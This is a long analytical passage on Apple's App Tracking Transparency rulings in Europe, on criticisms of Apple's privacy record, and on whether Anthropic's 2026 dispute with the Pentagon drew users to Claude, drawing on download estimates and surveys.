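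One survey result helps Apple's case, because three quarters of people refused even when asked in its friendlier style. After ATT, the share of American iPhone users whom advertisers could track fell by about 55 percentage points. If friendlier wording had preserved 12 of those points, it would have prevented less than a quarter of the fall. This calculation is rough because it combines a survey with data from real phones, but it suggests that most of the damage to advertisers came from having to ask at all, and that a fair prompt would have hurt them almost as much.

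### Asking for the same permission twice

European publishers also complain about the number of prompts. European data protection law already requires many apps to get consent for personalised advertising, and publishers usually ask for it on their own screen. If they want the phone's advertising identifier (IDFA), Apple makes them show the ATT prompt as well. Apple's own personalised advertising needs only one request.

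A user has to agree twice to allow tracking but can prevent it by refusing once. If 60 of every 100 users agree on the publisher's screen and half of those then refuse on Apple's, the publisher can use the identifier for only 30 users, although 60 gave the consent the law requires.

ZAW, the German advertising federation, says in *Anticompetitive Effects of Apple’s App Tracking Transparency Framework* that the additional prompt cut revenue at some publishers by up to 80%. That figure is the worst case in a complaint by interested parties, so we can infer little from it about the typical publisher.

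In March 2025 the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence (2025), fined Apple €150 million for how it had implemented ATT between April 2021 and July 2023. The authority had investigated after complaints from four advertising and media associations and, later, a group of online publishers. According to PPC Land, it found that Apple had made consent needlessly complicated and had put smaller publishers at a disadvantage. Smaller publishers have less data of their own to use when they can't get it from others. According to LexBlog, the authority left Apple to decide how to fix the problem.

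Italy's competition authority fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025 because developers had to ask users twice for consent to tracking. It relied on Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits abuse of a dominant position. The law firm Steptoe sees the case as part of a growing overlap between privacy law and competition law.

Together, the French and Italian fines come to about €249 million, less than a thousandth of Apple's annual revenue. They are too small to change what Apple finds profitable. A required change to the prompt could matter more, because it would affect what every user sees.

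### The German settlement

The Bundeskartellamt opened its case in June 2022. In February 2025 it gave Apple its preliminary view that the company's conduct "may amount to unequal treatment and self-preferencing", which means favouring its own services over those of companies that depend on its platform. It objected to the steering in the two prompts and to the duplicate requests for consent, but not to the existence of ATT. The Bundeskartellamt's president, Andreas Mundt, said Apple may protect users more than the law requires, but its rules must "not treat its own offerings better than those of its competitors".

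Apple first responded by warning that it might withdraw ATT. "Europe may force us to withdraw this feature," it said in a statement that the blogger Michael Tsai quoted in *Europe vs. App Tracking Transparency* in October 2025. By December, the Bundeskartellamt was consulting the industry on changes Apple had offered. The regulator made the final version binding in August 2026.

Under the settlement, Apple must remove the warning hand and the word "tracking" from the ATT prompt, and make the wording and order of choices in the two prompts more similar. The authority described the elements being removed as "possibly discouraging symbols and wording" (quoted in MacRumors, 2026). Both prompts must explain accurately what will happen to the user's data, and developers get up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data.

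Rijo describes a sample of the new prompt that Apple published in September. The app requests permission to "link your app activity with data from other companies' apps", and the user can choose "Allow" or "Reject". The old refusal button, "Ask App Not to Track", sounded like a request that the app might ignore. "Reject" is clearer, so the new prompt isn't simply a concession to advertisers.

Publishers can now deal with the duplicate requests in one of three ways:

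- They can put everything the law requires into Apple's prompt, so that the user answers once.
- They can keep two prompts and mention in Apple's that the user has already consented under data protection law. If she refused on the publisher's screen, they may not show her Apple's prompt.
- They can continue to show two unconnected prompts, with the new design for Apple's.

An independent trustee will supervise Apple, try to settle its disputes with publishers and report to the Bundeskartellamt. The obligations last seven years after Apple implements them. This arrangement provides closer supervision than a fine, because publishers can take complaints to the trustee without starting a new case.

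The associations that brought the complaint were only partly satisfied. In ZAW's *Apple must amend ATTF rules* (2026), they object that many publishers will still have to show two prompts and that the settlement doesn't stop Apple from using some data without consent. Their more basic objection is that a powerful platform shouldn't be able to impose its own privacy rules on top of the law. The Bundeskartellamt rejected that view, under which ATT would have been unlawful however fairly Apple applied it.

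### Did Germany find that Apple broke the law?

Accounts of the settlement conflict on whether the authority found an infringement. In its press release, ZAW welcomes a "clear finding of an infringement" of German and European law. Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* describes Apple's conduct only as "potentially breaching competition rules". PPC Land, which quotes the authority's documents at length, reports that the case ended without a fine or a finding of infringement.

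PPC Land is very probably right. Apple rejected the authority's preliminary assessment but offered to change its prompts anyway. By making that offer binding, the Bundeskartellamt could close the case without a final ruling on whether Apple had broken the law. ZAW had asked for such a ruling, in the form of a prohibition, but didn't get one.

The difference matters because ZAW describes the decision as a "substantial basis" for damages claims. Without a formal finding, a company that sues Apple in Germany will probably have to prove the infringement on its own. The lack of a finding doesn't clear Apple, though, since the French and Italian authorities fined it over the same system and the Bundeskartellamt never withdrew its objections.

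### Do the changes apply only in Germany?

PPC Land and ZAW say the German settlement covers users whose App Store billing address and device are in Germany. Reuters reports that the changes will apply in almost all European Union countries, while *Apple settles German antitrust probe into app tracking policy with EU changes* (Hirst and Crofts, 2026) describes a rollout across the whole EU.

Apple's September 16, 2026 notice to developers largely resolves the conflict. The German decision is binding only in Germany, but Apple is making the new prompt available throughout the EU. According to Rijo, the new prompt will be the only version in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania, while developers in other EU countries can choose between the old and new versions. Apple attributes the changes to agreements with "select European competition authorities", which it doesn't name. The inclusion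 of Poland and Romania suggests Apple has an understanding with the authorities there too. The seven-year term and the trustee are part of the German settlement.

The new prompt comes with iOS 27.2, which developers were still testing in the autumn of 2026. On the forum page Apple's *App Tracking Transparency*, a games developer who had read Apple's instructions understood that existing apps would show the new version in the five countries without their developers doing anything. Apple's deadline is four months after the formal delivery of the German decision, which is dated August 13, so it falls in mid-December at the earliest.

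### Is Apple bound by the same rule?

The dispute has also reached the British courts, where ATT Collective Action Limited brought a £2 billion claim against Apple in September 2026 on behalf of thousands of British app developers. Mobilegamer.biz's *Apple faces £2bn claim from UK app developers over App Tracking Transparency* (2026) reports that Ann Pope, a former senior director for antitrust at the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, leads the case. She said privacy "should be applied fairly". The claim is that Apple imposed stricter consent requirements on other companies than on itself. No court has yet decided whether Apple owes the claimants anything.

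Apple replied that it was "bound by the exact same requirements as all developers" (Tsai, 2026, *UK App Tracking Transparency Lawsuit*). But the Bundeskartellamt had written on its page *Proceedings against Apple* that the strict requirements apply only to other companies, "not to Apple itself".

Apple's statement is defensible if one accepts its definition of tracking. Apple says it doesn't link its data with other companies' data, and any company that uses only its own data can avoid the prompt too.

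Apple's data covers much more than its own apps. In a description quoted by Baviskar and colleagues, Apple says the data it uses to personalise advertisements includes the apps people download, their in-app purchases and subscriptions, and the apps they open frequently. Many of those apps belong to other companies. If someone subscribes to a dating app through the App Store, Apple has a record of the subscription because it runs the shop. A competitor would have to get the same fact from the dating company, and Apple would call that tracking.

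Apple can learn a good deal about what its customers do with other companies' products without linking data between companies, so it gives up much less than others do by following the same rule. Because Apple wrote the definition and already had the data, wording the rule the same way for everyone is weak evidence that it treats everyone equally.

The definition also can't explain the difference between the prompts. Even if linking data between companies calls for a stronger warning, Apple didn't need to list the choices in a different order or give itself more room to describe the benefits. Apple still defends the old ATT prompt as "clear, easy-to-understand and effective", and told Reuters that German data protection authorities agreed. According to PPC Land, those authorities support ATT as a matter of policy, partly because some publishers don't fully comply with the law, but they don't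 consider it legally necessary. Their support for the rule doesn't settle whether Apple's gentler treatment of itself was fair.

### What did Apple gain?

In a 2021 paper, Feng Zhu and Sokol, who also worked on the prompt experiment, argued that Apple was using privacy as a cover for harming competition. According to Baviskar and colleagues, the paper treats ATT as a potentially anticompetitive tactic that might also leave users worse off. This accusation goes further than the authorities' objections to the prompts because it concerns Apple's reasons for creating the rule. Sokol's past work for Meta is a reason to examine the argument closely, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

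Apple had at least two ways to profit from the rule. One was commissions, which it often takes when users pay for an app or for something in it. It generally gets no share of an app's advertising revenue, so a developer who replaced advertising with subscriptions would start paying Apple. The Bundeskartellamt found that app publishers earn up to 60% of their turnover through Apple's distribution system, so even a modest shift to subscriptions could have been valuable to Apple.

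Developers hardly shifted from advertising to upfront prices after ATT. In Kesler's four-year study, ATT raised the likelihood that an app charged an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points, or about seven apps in 10,000. Apple may still have hoped for such a shift, but a large one would have been the best evidence that it did.

Apple could also have gained by selling more advertising itself. A game developer who can no longer find likely players through Facebook can pay to appear in App Store searches instead. Apple can see the search, the download and any purchase made through the App Store without using the identifier it withholds from others.

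PPC Land reports that Apple's advertising business has expanded from App Store searches to Maps, and that a 2026 ranking by the analytics company Singular put it in the top tier of mobile advertising networks. The British claimants say it kept expanding while developers lost revenue. None of this shows how much ATT contributed. Apple reports advertising only as part of its much larger services revenue, and it has created new places to show advertisements, which would have increased sales even without ATT. Meta's advertising business has also grown since ATT began, so growth alone doesn't show who benefited from the rule.

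The case that Apple used privacy merely as a cover is weaker than the case that it treated others unfairly. Jobs was recommending repeated requests for permission in 2010, long before ATT, and refusing the prompt denies advertisers an identifier they valued. Apple also told the German authority that ATT helps position it as a company offering a high level of data protection. That is a commercial motive, but it depends on ATT protecting people. Apple could have wanted to protect its users, strengthen its brand and sell more advertising, and the evidence doesn't show which mattered most.

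### Could a fairer rule have protected users as well?

The American privacy group EPIC defends ATT because it closed a large gap that advertising companies had exploited, though EPIC admits that ATT doesn't solve every privacy problem. EPIC fears European competition authorities will weaken this protection. Its argument is strongest against ZAW's position, which would leave publishers with only the consent screens they design themselves. It is weaker against the German settlement, because apps still need the user's permission to read the identifier.

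Apple warned that it might have to withdraw ATT, implying that Europeans had to choose between the existing prompt and no protection. Less than a year later, it agreed to keep ATT with a different prompt. Apple could have offered a similar prompt in 2021, with equally neutral wording for itself and everyone else, and users would still have been able to refuse tracking with one tap. Protecting users therefore doesn't seem to have required the unequal treatment.

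The new prompt could still protect people less well. A publisher can use the 4,000 characters to explain honestly how advertising pays for its journalism, or to wear readers down until they tap "Allow". Mundt said the authority was "expressly not" trying to produce as much consent as possible, and publishers will have to accept whatever rates result. If more people agree once iOS 27.2 arrives, the increase alone won't show whether the old prompt frightened them or the new one persuaded them. Researchers would also need to ask people what they thought they had agreed to, as Baviskar and colleagues did for location.

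## Where else has Apple been accused of hypocrisy about privacy?

The disputes over ATT concern a rule that Apple wrote for other companies. Critics have also accused Apple of failing to live up to its privacy advertising in its own business, and five of their accusations are serious enough to examine. In some of these cases Apple broke a promise, while in others it only did less than people expected. The reputation models count only the broken promises as cheating.

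### Google's payments for the Safari default

Safari sends searches to Google unless the user chooses another search engine, and Google pays Apple for that default position. The payments reached $20 billion in 2022, according to Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Payments to Apple Reached $20 Billion in 2022, Cue Says* (2024) took the figure from court documents in the US antitrust case against Google, and Quartz described it as the first confirmation of an exact sum. Trial slides from the US Department of Justice (2024) show that Google shares 36% of its net advertising revenue with Apple under a contract that runs until 2026, with options to renew through 2031. In 2020 the payments equalled 17.5% of Apple's operating income, according to TipRanks.

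At a 36% share, Apple's $20 billion implies that Google earned about $56 billion from these searches in 2022. Each 1% increase in that revenue would have earned Apple another $200 million.

Critics say Apple condemns data collection while taking a large share of the proceeds. In his 2014 letter, Tim Cook invited customers to judge companies by how they make money, but the only advertising business he mentioned was iAd. He left out Google's payment to be the default search engine on Apple devices, which Bloomberg later reported as $1 billion for that year. A 2013 internal Apple presentation, released in the Google antitrust case, called Android "a massive tracking device".

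Apple's defence is that Google has the best search engine. Cook gave Axios this answer in 2018 and pointed to Safari's private browsing and tracking protection, though he admitted that they weren't perfect. Mulholland (2026), writing for Google in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, says that Apple made the same point when it testified in court.

Apple may have chosen Google as Safari's default search engine for its quality, but that doesn't explain why Google pays for the position. If every Safari user would have picked Google anyway, being the default would be worth nothing to Google. Google must expect to lose many searches without it, either because people seldom change a default or because a competitor would buy the position. So some iPhone owners probably give Google their searches because Apple took the money.

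Apple never promised to refuse such payments, and accepting them doesn't require it to give Google a profile of anyone. But the payments weaken Cook's argument that Apple's incentives make it trustworthy, because Apple earns more when Google earns more from advertising to iPhone owners, even though Google collects the data.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly. Kimmelman notes that Mehta identified Google's payments to be the default search engine as the central anticompetitive conduct, but declined to ban them in his September 2025 remedies decision. Mehta feared that a ban would give Google a windfall, harm the companies it pays and disrupt service for consumers. Bloomberg Government's *Apple Gains on US Ruling That Spares Search Deal With Google* (2025) reports that Google can no longer sign exclusive contracts but can still pay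 to be the default. iClarified's *Judge Preserves Apple's Multi-Billion Dollar Google Search Deal in Antitrust Ruling* (2025) adds that Mehta limited such deals to one year so that competitors can bid annually.

The remedies took effect on February 3, 2026, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026), but both sides have appealed. MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and the states think Mehta made a legal error in rejecting a ban on payments. Without a ban, the states argue, Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The Justice Department and Google asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as December 9, 2026, according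 to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. A ban would cost Apple billions of dollars, but it would also test Apple's defence, because its claim about quality would be much easier to believe if it kept Google as the default for nothing.

### Did the payments buy Google an exemption from ATT?

When Meta's finance chief, David Wehner, gave investors his $10 billion forecast in February 2022, he also accused Apple of treating Google more leniently. He said Apple required its tracking prompt in apps but not in browsers, so search advertising could use more outside data than Meta's apps could. He argued that because Apple took billions of dollars a year from Google's search advertising, "the incentive clearly is for this policy discrepancy to continue".

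Wehner was right that the rules differ, because a website opened in Safari doesn't have to show the ATT prompt. Apple's 36% share also gave it the incentive he described. Google did benefit, since some advertisers moved spending from Meta to Google after ATT.

The evidence supports Wehner's claim that Apple had a motive to favour Google, but Wehner offered no evidence that the payments influenced how Apple designed ATT. There are also other explanations for Google's advantage. Google's own iPhone apps have to follow ATT, and Google said it would stop using the IDFA in them rather than show the prompt. Apple restricted tracking in browsers by another method, since Safari had blocked third-party cookies, a common means of following people between websites, since 2020. Search advertising also needs less outside data, because a search for running shoes already shows Google what the person wants.

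### Chinese customers' data

In February 2018 Apple handed the operation of iCloud in mainland China to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), a company owned by the provincial government of Guizhou. Chinese law had begun to require foreign cloud services to work with a local operator and keep data in the country. As *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, notes, Apple confirms in its privacy statement for these customers that their photos, documents and other iCloud data stay in China.

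The New York Times investigated the arrangement in 2021. It reported that state employees physically managed the computers, that Apple kept the encryption keys in the Chinese data centres, and that Apple had given up the encryption technology it used elsewhere because China would not allow it. Security experts told the newspaper that Apple could hardly stop the Chinese government from accessing the data. The Times did not find that the government had accessed it.

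By the Times's count, Apple gave Chinese authorities the contents of iCloud accounts in nine cases up to mid-2020, compared with more than 10,000 cases in the United States since 2013. Apple's figures cover only the requests it receives, so they would not include any data that a government obtained through the company running the computers.

In 2018 Apple said it had argued unsuccessfully against putting iCloud under these laws, and that closing the service would have been worse for its customers. It told the Times that it had never compromised the security of users in China and that it controlled the keys.

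This episode comes closest to breaking one of Apple's precise promises. In the 2014 letter, Cook wrote that Apple had "never allowed access to our servers" and never would. Apple could answer that the computers in Guizhou aren't its servers, or that access to a machine full of encrypted data isn't access to the data, though few readers of the letter would have expected either distinction.

The arrangement in China, which covered the whole country, also contrasts awkwardly with Apple's refusal to help the FBI open one phone in the San Bernardino case. Apple could fight the American order in court and appeal to the public, whereas in China its realistic alternative was to give up iCloud and perhaps endanger a market that supplied about a fifth of its revenue. That explains the decision, but it also means that whether Apple resists a demand depends on which government makes it.

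Advanced Data Protection (ADP), an optional setting that Apple introduced in December 2022, could largely answer the charge because it leaves the keys to most iCloud data only on the customer's own devices. Apple says ADP is available everywhere except the United Kingdom, but *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* notes that Apple's support pages for ADP don't say whether customers whose accounts are run by GCBD can turn it on.

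### The people listening to Siri

In July 2019 The Guardian reported that Apple was sending some recordings made by its voice assistant, Siri, to contractors who graded Siri's responses. Siri sometimes mistook another sound for its wake phrase and started recording. A contractor told the newspaper that he and his colleagues had overheard medical conversations, drug deals and couples having sex.

Apple replied that reviewers heard less than 1% of daily Siri activations and that the recordings weren't linked to a customer's Apple ID. The contractor said the recordings came with location and contact details, which could be enough to identify someone. Apple had not told customers plainly that other people might listen.

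Apple suspended the programme within about a week. At the end of August it apologised for not "fully living up to our high ideals" and promised to keep recordings only from customers who opted in, and to let only its own employees listen to them.

The report appeared six months after Apple promised on a Las Vegas billboard that what happens on an iPhone stays on the iPhone. Apple also hadn't asked users for permission in plain English, which was Steve Jobs's test for privacy. This looks more like carelessness than a plan to exploit customers, because Apple wanted the recordings to improve Siri, but the intrusion was the same for the people whose conversations the contractors heard.

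Customers sued, and some went beyond the newspaper's report by claiming that they saw advertisements for things they had mentioned in private conversations near their devices, such as Air Jordan shoes. If Apple had passed on Siri recordings for advertising, it would have broken a specific promise in Cook's letter, which listed Siri among the services whose data iAd did not receive. Apple said it had never used Siri data to build marketing profiles and had never sold it to anyone.

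Apple admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay $95 million in a settlement that became public in January 2025. American customers could claim up to $20 per device. No court ruled on the advertising claim, and a simpler explanation for the ads is that people who talk about a pair of shoes have often searched for them too. The settlement was worth less than two hours of Apple's revenue in fiscal 2026, so it can't have done much to deter Apple from similar mistakes.

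### Scanning photos for child abuse

In August 2021 Apple announced that American customers' iPhones would check their photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud. The phone would convert each photo into a digital fingerprint that would stay the same if someone resized the image. The phone would compare that fingerprint with those of images that child-protection organisations had already identified, and attach the encrypted result to the upload. Apple could read the results only after an account reached about 30 matches. An employee would then review the matching images and report the account if they showed abuse. Apple estimated that the system would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year.

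Apple had a serious reason for the plan. In 2020 Facebook made more than 20 million reports of suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, while Apple made 265. Other companies find such images by scanning files on their own servers. Apple argued its method was more private because it would learn nothing about photos that didn't match known abuse images.

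More than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to drop the plan. They objected that a phone able to search for one set of images could search for another, and that governments might demand that Apple add political images. Apple said it would refuse. It also planned to use only fingerprints supplied by organisations in at least two countries, so that no single government could insert its own.

Critics could answer with Apple's own argument from the San Bernardino case, that once it built a tool, it would receive more orders to use it. The same argument applies to scanning software, and Apple's promise to refuse is less convincing because it had already accepted China's terms for iCloud.

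Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, on the day it announced ADP. When a child-safety group objected in 2023, an Apple privacy executive defended the decision by warning of a slippery slope, much as critics of the plan had. In 2024, victims of child abuse sued Apple for not scanning. Apple faced complaints either way because each choice sacrificed something valuable. It never turned the system on for customers, so it didn't break a promise to them. But a phone that reported on its owner's photos would have been hard to reconcile with the Las Vegas billboard.

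### Advanced Data Protection in the United Kingdom

Without Advanced Data Protection (ADP), Apple holds the keys to much of a customer's iCloud data and can decrypt it when the authorities produce a warrant. In January 2025, Britain's Home Office secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data that ADP protected. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that the order, called a technical capability notice, covered users worldwide.

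In February 2025 Apple stopped offering ADP to new users in the UK. It gave no reason because the law prevented it from revealing the order, according to Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026). Without ADP, users cannot end-to-end encrypt ten kinds of iCloud data, including photos, notes and device backups. Fifteen other kinds, such as health data and saved passwords, remain end-to-end encrypted, as do iMessage and FaceTime. But an iCloud backup made without ADP can contain a key to the customer's stored messages, so those messages can be exposed too.

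The UK dropped the worldwide order after months of objections from the Trump administration, but EFF (2025), an American digital rights group, notes that Apple did not restore ADP. The Home Office then issued a new order limited to British users, though reports differ on the date. Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new ‘backdoor’ order over Apple encryption* cites a Financial Times report that gives September 2025, while The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*, a Reuters report, gives July. Euronews (2026) reported that Apple's challenge to the worldwide order ended in October 2025 and that the company filed a new complaint in July 2026.

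On November 19, 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) officially confirmed that the UK government had given Apple a notice. The government had argued that even admitting this would harm national security. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the judges' reply that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew. The judges also found that ministers, senior officials or advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers about the notice.

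The tribunal hasn't decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. One question will be whether the government can use this power to regulate the security a company offers its customers. As of November 21, 2026, new customers in the UK still couldn't turn on ADP. Existing users could keep it for now, but Apple says they will have to turn it off to keep using iCloud. It hasn't set a deadline.

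The case against Apple is that it gave the UK government much of what it wanted. Martin (2026) writes in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that Apple appears to have effectively complied by withdrawing Advanced Data Protection (ADP). A government spokesperson said the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its existing ability to help investigators. By that description, Apple gives the government what it asked for when a customer doesn't have ADP.

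Apple replies that it has never built "a backdoor or master key" and never will. As far as anyone outside can tell, it has kept that promise. It withdrew ADP openly instead of secretly weakening it, and in the reputation models a seller who announces a lower quality isn't cheating. Apple also says that it can't turn ADP off for existing users, as one would expect if it really doesn't hold their keys.

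Secrecy still made Apple harder to judge in 2025, because the company couldn't tell British customers what it was resisting. In 2016 customers had been able to read both sides' arguments, and Apple gained a reputation for resistance.

### Which episodes broke a promise?

| Episode | Kind of charge | Closest promise | Did Apple break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's payments | Profiting from others' data collection | Cook's 2014 account of how Apple makes money | No, but the account was incomplete |
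| iCloud in China | Yielding to a government | Apple has never allowed access to its servers | Arguably |
| Siri recordings | Careless practice | "What happens on your iPhone, stays on your iPhone" | Yes |
| Photo scanning | Conflict between two goods | The same slogan | No, because Apple never launched it |
| ADP in the UK | Yielding to a government | Apple will never build a back door | No, as far as is known |

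The clearest contradiction involves a slogan. Apple has mostly kept its specific promises, except the one about its servers. But customers who remember the billboard and have never read the letter will feel misled more often than you would expect from the table.

### Did any of this hurt Apple?

None of the five episodes had a visible effect on Apple's sales. In the last quarter of 2019, after the Siri report, iPhone revenue was about 8% higher than a year earlier. In the last quarter of 2021, after the photo-scanning announcement, it was up about 9%. Annual sales in Greater China, which includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, fell in fiscal 2019, and Apple blamed a slowing economy. By fiscal 2021 they had reached about $68 billion, up from $52 billion in 2018. Apple doesn't publish separate sales figures for the UK.

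These totals rule out a mass departure of customers, but not a modest loss. If the Siri report had cost Apple 1% of its iPhone revenue in late 2019, that would have been more than $500 million, and nobody could have separated it from the effects of new models and prices.

There is less evidence about trust. In a Washington Post poll from November 2021, three months after the photo-scanning announcement, Americans gave Apple mixed ratings for handling personal data responsibly, as they did Google and Microsoft. Amazon, which doesn't present itself as a privacy company, was rated slightly higher. A single poll can't show whether trust in Apple had fallen, but it suggests that years of privacy advertising had not made Apple much more trusted than the other companies.

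Customers may not have noticed. This is plausible for ADP, which they have to find in the settings and turn on, and for iCloud in China among American or European buyers who never use it. It is less plausible for the Siri recordings and the photo-scanning plan, which were international news.

Apple's rivals also looked no better, so Apple could break a privacy promise and still be the most private choice available. In the months before the Siri report, journalists had revealed that people working for Amazon and Google also listened to recordings from their voice assistants. Customers who objected to Apple's plan to scan photos had little reason to move their photos to Google, which already scanned photos on its servers. And for anyone who dislikes Google's payments to Apple, the main alternative to an iPhone runs Google's software.

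Switching costs probably protected Apple as well, but they can't be the whole explanation, because someone buying a first smartphone has much less to move. The sales figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

Apple also responded to some complaints before customers had much time to leave. It suspended the Siri programme in about a week and postponed photo scanning in about a month, which suggests that it feared for its reputation even without a fall in sales. Both reversals cost Apple little money, but it has kept Google's payments and its arrangement in China, and giving up either could cost it billions of dollars a year.

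## Does a reputation for safety win customers for an AI company?

Apple reports revenue quarterly, so nobody can tell how many customers it gained by refusing the FBI. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 to loosen its terms for the US military is easier to study because research firms estimate daily app downloads. Their estimates show a large, sudden rise in demand for Claude, but not how many of the new users stayed. There are also good reasons to doubt that people came because they thought Claude behaved more safely.

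### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's contracts prohibited the military from using Claude for mass surveillance or in weapons that can decide to attack without human intervention. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic confronts one of the biggest crises of its five-year existence*, reports that Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, gave Anthropic until Friday, February 27, to drop these restrictions and allow use for "any lawful purpose". If Anthropic refused, it could lose a $200 million contract. Hegseth also threatened to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which would stop companies that do business with the military from using its models.

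Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company "cannot in good conscience" comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Pentagon standoff signals a broader corporate pushback*. That Friday, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, his administration designated the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI agreed to supply the military instead. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic over the designation in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its First Amendment rights. In September, a divided appeals panel let the designation stand, and Anthropic now wants all of that court's judges to reconsider it.

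### The comparison with San Bernardino

Within days, Alex Kantrowitz compared Amodei's refusal with Tim Cook's in the San Bernardino case. In Big Technology's *Dario’s Choice and Anthropic’s Future*, he argues that the fight with the FBI strengthened Apple's reputation for privacy and won it trust that long outlasted the case. He thought Anthropic's stand could give its brand "a similar halo", but considered its position much less straightforward because Apple had never suffered comparable repercussions. A government ban could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars, if not billions.

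Two other differences should have made it easier for Anthropic to win customers. Google, Facebook and Twitter supported Apple in 2016, so people who admired Apple's stand had no obvious competitor to leave in protest. In 2026 OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's deal on the day of the deadline, and anyone who objected could delete ChatGPT. Changing chatbots is also far easier than changing phones, and Claude's website soon had instructions for importing the "memory" that another chatbot had built up. If a public stand on principle can win customers, it should have won some for Anthropic.

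### What customers did

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower for the days around the deadline.

| Change from the day before | Friday, February 27 | Saturday, February 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's US downloads | +37% | +51% |
| Claude's in-app subscription revenue | +28% | +25% |
| ChatGPT's US downloads | +14% | −13% |
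| ChatGPT's US uninstalls | not reported | +295% |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT | not reported | +775% |

Claude's downloads roughly doubled in two days. It reached first place in Apple's US App Store on Saturday and passed ChatGPT in US downloads for the first time on Monday, March 2. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that his company's deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*.

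The percentages make the revolt against ChatGPT look bigger than it was. One-star reviews kept rising, but ChatGPT still received just over 5,000 of them on the Monday, when it had more than 900 million weekly users, and people can post a bad review and keep using the service. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on the Saturday, but some fall from Friday to Saturday is normal because many people use chatbots for work. Lee puts the fall in users from the previous week at only 2%, although visits to ChatGPT's website were down 17%.

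Claude had also been climbing before the dispute. An Anthropic spokesperson told EMARKETER (*Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*) that the app ranked 42nd on February 8, the day of the Super Bowl, and had been in the top ten nearly every day since. That may be a little generous, since Sensor Tower's rankings put it more than 20 places below the top on February 22. But they also put it at 124th in late January, so it had risen a long way before Hegseth's deadline.

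Google's Gemini gained too, with US downloads up 9% over the same two days, compared with a usual daily rise of about 2%. Google had reportedly been willing to accept the Pentagon's terms, so the new users can't have chosen Gemini for its limits on military use. Some may just have wanted to leave ChatGPT, and a week of headlines about AI probably brought in others.

### Did the new users stay and pay?

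Anthropic said in early March that its paid subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year. That increase includes growth from before the dispute, and neither it nor Sensor Tower's estimates track whether the people who arrived that weekend stayed. The rise in subscription revenue is better evidence of commitment than the downloads, because subscribing costs money, but it doesn't show whether new subscribers renewed after the first month.

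Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, gives a rough idea of Claude's position by June. Zou works for Profound, a company that helps brands become visible to AI models, and surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. About 34% had used Claude in the past month, but it was the main assistant for only 7%, compared with 58% for ChatGPT and 25% for Gemini. The survey has no earlier round, so it can't rule out that Claude had grown a good deal from a very low base, but Claude hadn't replaced ChatGPT for most people.

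Among Claude's users, 34% had a paid plan, compared with 32% of ChatGPT's. Plans provided by employers and schools account for the difference. Only 23% of Claude's users had a paid personal plan, against 25% of ChatGPT's, so there is no sign that individuals were more willing to spend their own money on Claude.

The survey's results on trust also cast doubt on the value of a safety brand. Zou asked people which AI companies they trusted most. Among people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41% placed it in their top three. The equivalent figures were 54% for ChatGPT and 60% for Gemini. Four months after Anthropic's widely publicized ethical stand, the company still had less trust among people who knew it only by reputation than its two larger rivals did.

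Claude's own users rated it much higher, with 76% putting it in their top three. Zou concludes that challengers earn trust through use rather than reputation, but admits that people who already trusted Claude may have been more likely to try it. If use does raise trust, it is probably because people who find Claude helpful assume that Anthropic is responsible in other ways too. Using Claude shows them little about how the company trains its models or handles their data.

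The public as a whole did not take Anthropic's side either. Robbins (2026) reports a March survey of 1,000 Americans by the communications agency Team Lewis, in which 48% approved of labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk and 24% disapproved. Opinions were not very settled, since 61% also wanted AI companies to have at least a limited say in military uses of AI. An app as small as Claude can still grow quickly with the support of a minority. By one estimate, it had 500,000 downloads worldwide on February 28, and a month of downloads at that rate would equal less than 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

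### What were customers rewarding?

The refusal concerned what the military may do with Claude, not how safely Claude behaves. The model that a new subscriber tried that weekend would have made the same mistakes and resisted the same jailbreaks if Amodei had given in. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, suggested an indirect connection. Future versions of Claude learn about Claude partly from news reports, so Anthropic may have feared that giving in would set them a bad example.

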